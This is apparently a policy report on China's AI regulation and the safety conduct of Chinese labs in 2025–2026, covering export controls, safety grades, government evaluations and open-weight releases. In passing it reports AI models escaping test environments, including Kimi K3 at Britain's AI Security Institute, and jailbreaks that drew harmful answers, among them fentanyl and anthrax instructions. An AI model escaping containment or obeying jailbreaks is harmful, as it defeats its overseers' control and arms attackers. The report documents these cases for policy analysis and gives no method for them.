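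Officials have also reacted to accidents abroad. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance over models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. American models had done so that summer, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. No penalty against Moonshot has become public, but the escape probably did not violate a Chinese rule, since it happened in a British test.

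Chinese regulators also worked on more familiar harms in 2026. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect in July. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to hand a conversation to a human if someone talked of suicide. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by mid-July the authorities had also started building a safety benchmark for large models, whose concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

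### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed limits on exports of AI technology. Their Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue of export restrictions. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

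The proposed bans cover AI that can write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. They also cover powerful agents for military and government use, and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive data category (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

For large models, a company would need a license to export the weights, source code or training methods if the model met any one of three conditions:

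- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much, while by Epoch AI's estimate xAI's Grok 4 used five times the threshold in 2025.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 qualify, including Kimi K3.
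- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, amount of use, training efficiency or safety. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

The exceptions are wide. Technology that is already public would not need a license. The Commerce Ministry said, in answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or online service. Labs that publish a model's weights would get "automatic" licenses almost as soon as they applied.

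Nobody knows how automatic these licenses would be. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China has no automatic licensing procedure for technology, and that its automatic licenses for goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials to use the licenses mainly to monitor releases of open models, but says they could later use them to delay or block a release.

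One part of the announcement took effect at once. Companies must now register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or come under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. The publication links the clause on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to undo the deal.

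The rest was still a proposal on 3 December, more than two weeks after the comment period closed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

The draft may have given labs a reason to hurry. ChinaTalk observes that because public technology is exempt, a lab can avoid the rule by publishing its next large model before the rule takes effect. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement, but four days is too short to show that the draft caused the release, and DeepSeek has always published much of its work. Other labs became more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities.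 If the draft was the reason, a trailing state made several of its labs more careful at once, before it had adopted the rule.

### The rules beside the gap

On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said it was speeding up work on AI legislation and safety standards, which would cover a model from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, the fullest account of the briefing, reports that companies would get transition periods and could experiment under supervision in particular industries. Wang Ruomeng, the official who gave the briefing, also said companies should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. A duty to disclose accidents would be a real change for labs whose mistakes outsiders seldom hear about, but in November it was only a plan.

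The table lists these measures alongside the gap in capability, for which only the direction of change matters here. The early figures for the gap are American leads on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. According to Stanford's AI Index, that lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and was 2.7% in March 2026.

| Date | Measure | Gap in capability around then | Does it bind? | What it covers | Known enforcement |
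|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Generative AI measures, softened from April draft | Over 300 Arena points in May | Yes | Content and data in public services | Registration before launch; action against thousands of products in 2025 |
| 2023–2025 | General AI law | Down to 1.7% on Arena by February 2025 | No; never adopted | Would have covered AI in general | None |
| September 2024 | Safety framework 1.0 | Between 9.3% and 1.7% on Arena | No | Content, misuse, future loss of control | None |
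| September 2025 | Safety framework 2.0 | About 7 months on average since 2023 | No | Adds loss of control as a principle | None |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | 2.7% on Arena in March | Partly; sets duties but no known penalties | Misuse, agents' loss of control | None known |
| July 2026 | Rules on human-like services | 6 to 7 months | Yes | Content, emotional dependence, protection of minors | Too recent to judge |
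| September 2026 | Safety framework 3.0 | 6 to 7 months | No | All three, with detailed advice on agents | None |
| October 2026 | Announcement 48 | 6 to 7 months | Registration does; the bans and licenses are proposals | Exports of AI, including hacking tools | No penalties known |
| November 2026 | Planned laws and standards | 6 to 7 months | Not yet | Safety from development to use | None |

The binding rules deal mostly with content and services for the public. Loss of control appears mainly in non-binding documents. The agent guidelines are a partial exception, and the mandatory standard would be a full one.

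### Safety, political control or national assets

Observers give three explanations for these rules, and each implies different behavior if China is held further behind. If Beijing is worried about safety, its rules should depend on how dangerous the models are. If it wants political control, the gap should matter little, because even a weak chatbot can criticize the party. If it is protecting valuable technology, it should tighten the rules as its labs improve and loosen them as the labs fall behind.

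Each explanation fits some part of Announcement 48. The ministry said it wanted to stop misuse and keep AI under human control, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry was concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure. Colville's summary of the banned hacking tools includes AI that can escape test environments or copy itself, which are standard worries in AI safety. The license requirements for chip designs, memory and large computing clusters look more like efforts to protect industry. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on training data and minority-language technology as protecting state security.

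The top-ten rule is the hardest part of the draft to explain as a safety measure. A model could need an export license because it was one of the ten safest in the world, which makes sense only if the ministry sees a high ranking as a sign of value.

HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) argues that China used to fear that others would cut off its supplies, and now has assets of its own to protect. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* also quotes analysts on preventing an outflow of core technology. The announcement covers solar panels too, an industry that China leads. UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that the Commerce Ministry announced license requirements on 30 November for certain robots, their parts and their software. China is also strong in robotics, and the robot rules have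 a start date, while those for AI models are still a draft with generous exceptions.

The view that the government treats AI models as national assets therefore explains the export rules best, but not completely, because a government that mainly wanted to keep its best models to itself would be unlikely to promise automatic licenses to labs that give the weights away.

The safety frameworks are harder to explain as protection of assets, since they restrict no exports. They mix the other two motives. OhmyNews found that version 3.0 lists threats to the state's ideology alongside the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers discuss. Version 3.0 also classes supply cutoffs caused by other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk. By that definition, American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe and a domestic chip industry makes it safer. A count of mentions of "safety" in Chinese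 documents will therefore include some industrial policy.

Rules made for mixed motives can still be useful. The registration system that the CAC built to censor chatbots lets officials require tests before a launch, and they could add tests for dangerous abilities. But the order in which Beijing made its rules suggests that censorship was the higher priority. Censorship rules became binding within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while a mandatory standard on loss of control was still a draft more than three years after it.

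If countries limit the release of weights mainly to protect a valuable asset, a wider gap could do harm. A country with second-rate models has little to lose by publishing them and can win users by doing so, which is how ChinaTalk explains the openness of Chinese labs so far. Holding China further behind would then lead to more open Chinese models, and anyone can strip the safeguards from those. But these models would be weaker, and more dangerous American ones would already exist, so overall misuse could rise or fall.

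### Refusing to slow down, agreeing to talk

In September 2026, after Amodei and others had called for slower AI development, Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was more polite. He called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and a leading role for the United Nations, and said no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In the remarks quoted there, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Beijing is unlikely to favor one, since its new safety framework puts innovation first.

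Ten days later the White House announced that the two governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, which Trump calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents their new reporting channel would cover, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to share best practices for testing advanced models, Mint reported. The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two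 countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks.

A trailing state has good reasons to turn down a slowdown while agreeing to talk about tests. A slowdown on Amodei's terms would preserve the American lead, so even a government deeply worried about AI could refuse it. Suppose such a government would refuse 80% of the time, and one that didn't care about the risks would refuse 95%. For someone who began with even odds, a refusal would raise the probability that Beijing doesn't care about the risks from 50% to only 54%.

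Talking about tests is weak evidence too, because it requires almost no sacrifice from China. American labs and institutes have tested more capable models, so Chinese officials would probably learn more than they taught. A better sign of concern would be an agreement that required some sacrifice from Beijing, such as a promise to report a Chinese lab's accident within a fixed number of days. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published such an agreement.

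### Did the rules follow the gap?

Beijing loosened its rules in 2023, when the capability gap was widest, and has mostly tightened them since 2024, when the gap has been much smaller. That pattern fits the argument from trailing companies, which implies that Beijing would loosen its rules again if the gap widened.

The pattern reverses when the gap is measured in compute, because Beijing tightened its rules while it was falling further behind in chips. The compute gap is more relevant for judging export controls, since they act on chips, and here the record counts against the argument.

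Neither pattern deserves much weight. Three and a half years give only four yearly observations, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also assumes that each year is independent of the last, which is false for laws that build on one another. Almost anything that rose steadily from 2023 to 2026, such as the length of China's high-speed railways, would correlate with the growth in AI rules.

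The count of rules also depends on what one includes. Most of the tightening came from nonbinding frameworks, and the main loosening after 2023 was the abandonment of the AI law.

The models also changed during these years. In 2023 they mostly answered questions, and by 2026 they could break into other companies' systems. A government would have had reason to add rules about agents whether it was ahead, behind or level. The United States, which led throughout, is a useful comparison. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure the Chinese draft uses. Trump revoked this binding order in January 2025, the same year that China shelved its AI law. In 2026 both governments became stricter, and the US government asked its own labs to restrict some of their strongest models. The leading and trailing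 states moved in the same direction, which suggests that new capabilities and accidents mattered more than who was ahead.

A somewhat better test began in November 2026, when Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The new limit should widen the gap in compute for reasons unrelated to Chinese safety policy. If Beijing then delays the mandatory standard for agents or removes its burdensome parts, and officials cite the need to catch up, that will be the first direct evidence from a state's treatment of safety rules that trailing states act like trailing companies.

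## How Chinese labs have behaved while short of compute

Chinese labs are also trailing firms, so the record of Google, xAI and Meta may be a better guide to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) than to the Chinese government. Using that record to predict the government's behavior requires assuming both that Chinese labs behave like trailing American ones and that the Chinese state behaves like its labs. If each assumption independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both were true would be only 36%. Looking at the Chinese labs directly leaves only the second assumption, which would have a 60% chance of being true.

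The behavior of American firms would not predict that of Chinese labs if a shortage of chips changed what labs could achieve by rushing, or if Chinese law forced labs to run tests that American companies could skip. The behavior of Chinese labs would not predict that of the state if officials and labs wanted different things, or if the labs cut corners mainly to beat one another, because a government has no domestic competitor.

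### Grades for nine companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades Chinese and American labs on the same measures. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey it sent to each company, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is an average on the American grade scale, where a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. The table leaves out the existential safety and governance domains.

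| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | C- | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C- | F | D- | D | No |
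| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

The three leaders average 2.32, Meta and xAI 0.99, and the three Chinese labs 0.74. The gap between the leading and trailing American companies is about five times the gap between the trailing American companies and the Chinese labs, which supports the view that Chinese labs behave like other trailing firms. A chip shortage isn't needed to explain the Chinese labs' low scores, because the French company Mistral came last and export controls don't stop it from buying Nvidia's chips.

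A lack of money may explain part of the pattern. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Even if it were in no hurry, a company of that size would struggle to pay for the safety teams and outside testing that OpenAI can afford.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies report. All three Chinese labs failed in risk assessment, which covers a company's own tests and the outside testing it allows. They did better in current harms, where reviewers could use outsiders' benchmark results. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored above Meta and xAI in that category. The Index is therefore good evidence that Chinese labs publish little about their safety testing, but much weaker evidence that they do little of it.

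None of the three Chinese labs had published a safety framework, the document in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they wouldn't penalize companies just for leaving safety matters to regulators. Reviewers still called it "complete passivity" to defer entirely to the government on extreme risks. Since Beijing's guidance on loss of control is mostly nonbinding, the labs and the government may each be leaving the problem to the other.

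Between the Winter 2025 edition and this one, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. OpenAI and xAI also fell. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so small changes mean little. The Index also leaves out Moonshot and ByteDance, and its evidence predates the summer's strongest Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### What testers found

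Most of the published government tests of Chinese models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so it is not neutral, but it does publish results that favor Chinese labs. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on both cost and performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

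The starkest safety result came on 30 September 2025, when CAISI found that DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. In an informal test late that year, Alex Colville, then at the China Media Project, used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. He obtained instructions from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max for making fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI closed his team's accounts after one such prompt.

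CAISI's report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it is evidence of how far behind the company was, not of how careful it was. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its test set in advance, and two of its nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on.

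Safeguards were part of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, and the results were mixed:

- Testers gave the model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- On ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a flaw in Chrome's software, without any stated bad purpose, it never refused.
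- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.
- None of 31 public methods for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. When testers searched for new attacks, it held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American ones.

DeepSeek and Zhipu are under the same chip controls, so the shortage can't explain why Zhipu's safeguards were stronger.

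Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks on Chrome's software, it never managed to run its own code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

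These comparisons put Chinese models at some disadvantage. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu may add to its online service, but tested the safeguards of American models with their filters on. An attacker could also run GLM-5.2 without filters, so the test is realistic about misuse, but may understate how much safety work Zhipu does. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, argues that the provider's filter and the way testers frame a scenario can each change an estimate several-fold. Such changes probably wouldn't erase a difference as large as 94% against 8%, but they might erase smaller ones.

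The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results compare trailing Chinese labs with leading American ones. Testers would have to run the same requests on models from Meta and xAI to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being behind.

### Why the labs give their models away

Most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, which helps a trailing lab win users it couldn't easily win by selling access. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, a Gartner analyst quoted in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* said that open licensing and low prices would attract the developers and companies Moonshot needed to compete with closed Western models. Open release also suits a lab short of chips, because users who download the model run it on their own computers.

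Once people have copied an open model's weights, the lab can't recall them, see what users do with the model, ban those who misuse it, or make them install a safer version. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads in one month on Hugging Face, where other users had also posted 37 compressed versions. The lab's best chance to prevent misuse therefore comes before release. A day after Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI announced that it would delay its first open model in years to run more safety tests.

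The danger from an open model depends partly on how far it trails closed models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these labs, but the figures are the institute's.

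Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of its hacking ability. The company had trained the model to find security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew faster than expected. In Zhipu's own tests, its score on ExploitBench, which measures progress toward a working attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Two American models still scored higher, at 78.0% and 76.5%. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, Zhipu reported beating the best American models by less than one percentage point across 1,507 tasks, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

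Zhipu said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, and it gave selected security companies early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights roughly on schedule, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The license requires a safety review for very large companies that offer the model as a service. This gives Zhipu some influence over large cloud providers but none over a hacker who runs the model privately.

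Zhipu's two-week delay was also less unusual than it sounds. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after launching the model and four days after British and American testers reported that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Zhipu was more explicit about why it was waiting, but it waited only a few days longer. It also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, without waiting, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

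In October, Moonshot gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's capability by removing material about hacking from its training data and exercises. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, although it still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Filtering the training data is a promising safeguard for an open model because a user would have to teach it the missing skills, not just remove a refusal.

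A lab that cared only about catching up would not have done this voluntarily, but Moonshot may have been preparing for Beijing's draft export ban, which was about a week old at the time.

### Safety or a price?

Chinese labs became less open in November. Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 to subscribers on the 23rd and said it would publish the weights after completing its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Zhipu gave no date for publishing the weights. Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 model is available only through its online service, Tom's Hardware reported.

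Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* gives a commercial explanation: Zhipu is now well enough known to start charging, and safety is its official reason for delaying the weights. We would expect a company that is waiting for tests to publish the weights and some of the results when the tests are finished, and one that wants subscriptions to keep finding reasons to wait. Zhipu kept its word over GLM-5.3, which is some evidence for the safety explanation, but GLM-5.4 still has no release date.

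Even if Zhipu's motive is commercial, delaying the release of the weights has some use, because Zhipu can monitor users and block the worst of them while it keeps the weights.

### What the labs promised and what they publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for misuse before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on advanced risks. There are no penalties for breaking the commitments, and outsiders have little information to check whether companies are keeping them.

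At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the original signatories of an agreement to publish a safety framework by February 2025. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no such framework from Zhipu. Mistral also signed and has no full framework. Even xAI, the American company best known for breaking its Seoul promises, has published one.

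Chinese researchers have done some of the work that the companies haven't published. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should never cross. The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and reported that none had crossed a red line. The framework affects the leading companies only if they adopt it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expanded its AI safety testing in the autumn of 2026, according to Colville. That is a better sign than a pledge, but it doesn't show whether a failed test can stop a release.

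The documents that came with the 2026 models are uneven:

- **GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3:** Zhipu reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards, according to CAISI. Zhipu's model card *GLM-5.3* includes three hacking benchmarks but still nothing on how often the model refuses dangerous requests.
- **Kimi K3:** Moonshot published a technical report with the weights, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) noted. Anzen Research says the model arrived with an outside assessment of its capabilities but no audit of its honesty or alignment.
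- **DeepSeek V4:** DeepSeek published a technical report whose benchmarks made the model look closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. An earlier DeepSeek paper had disclosed that its model gave in to jailbreaks up to three times as often as comparable ones, an unflattering result that the company had no commercial reason to invent.
- **Qwen:** The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

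xAI, a trailing American lab, had published more about its model's dangers in its card for Grok 4.20 than Zhipu did four months later with GLM-5.3. Disclosure laws may account for much of the difference, and Chinese labs also give regulators test results that the public never sees.

### The shortage of autumn 2026

Washington's November limit on rented chips is also a partial test of how labs respond to scarcity. If the argument from trailing companies is right, the labs should test less and release sooner. So far, the limit has reportedly delayed releases.

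Zhipu planned to launch its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the company missed that date, and the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases major models six months apart. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

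The rule was only days old, so it can't have caused all of this. One source said that American labs' defenses against distillation had already delayed GLM-5.5. Moonshot had also found it harder to copy from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had switched to models from Google and Meta and was looking for computing power in Europe. These moves are attempts to replace what the labs lost, and they require no cuts to safety work.

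A shortage of compute can both slow a lab and tempt it to skip safety tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model needs 95 units of computing for training and 5 for safety tests, and the lab gets 100 units every six months. Skipping the tests would save about nine days. If the lab's supply is halved, the model takes a year and skipping the tests saves about 18 days. That makes skipping them more tempting, but it would recover only a tenth of the six months lost. The lab would do better to look for more chips or a more efficient design.

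Zhipu found a more efficient design. GLM-5.4 reuses an existing base model and runs 28 of its layers twice, which Zhipu says makes it as capable as a model about three or four times its size. The company announced it four days after the rule took effect, so the work must have begun earlier, either in response to older shortages or simply as good engineering. Independent testers have not yet confirmed the claim about its capability, and Zhipu admits the model tends to reason for too long.

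There is no direct evidence that any Chinese lab cut its safety testing because of the shortage, or that any lab protected its testing from the shortage. The Reuters report doesn't discuss testing, and the labs publish too little for an outsider to compare one release with the next. Zhipu's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.4 suggests that it didn't abandon safety work, but this evidence is an announcement of the work rather than a record of it. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be a better test, because the new rule will have affected how the labs trained them. If Zhipu waits less than two weeks before publishing GLM-5.5's weights, or Moonshot stops filtering its training data, scarcity may have made that lab less careful.

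### When the state slows a lab down

Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips that year also delayed the model, and that some of the pressure to use the chips came from Beijing. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still missed a planned May release. Visits to its chatbot's website fell by nearly 40% between February and July, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*.

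DeepSeek was losing users to Alibaba and Moonshot, yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly insisted on taking more time. Analysts said he could do so because a hedge fund finances the company and outside investors weren't pressing for a release. This is evidence that even firms don't always rush when they trail, and it suggests that a lab's source of funding may matter as much as its competitive position.

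The episode also weakens the case for predicting the state's behavior from the labs'. Chinese officials asked DeepSeek to use worse chips than it could get, to help build a domestic chip industry, and DeepSeek lost months. A government desperate to catch up would probably have wanted its most famous lab to use the best chips available. So even if a Chinese lab cut corners, that would not show that its government would.
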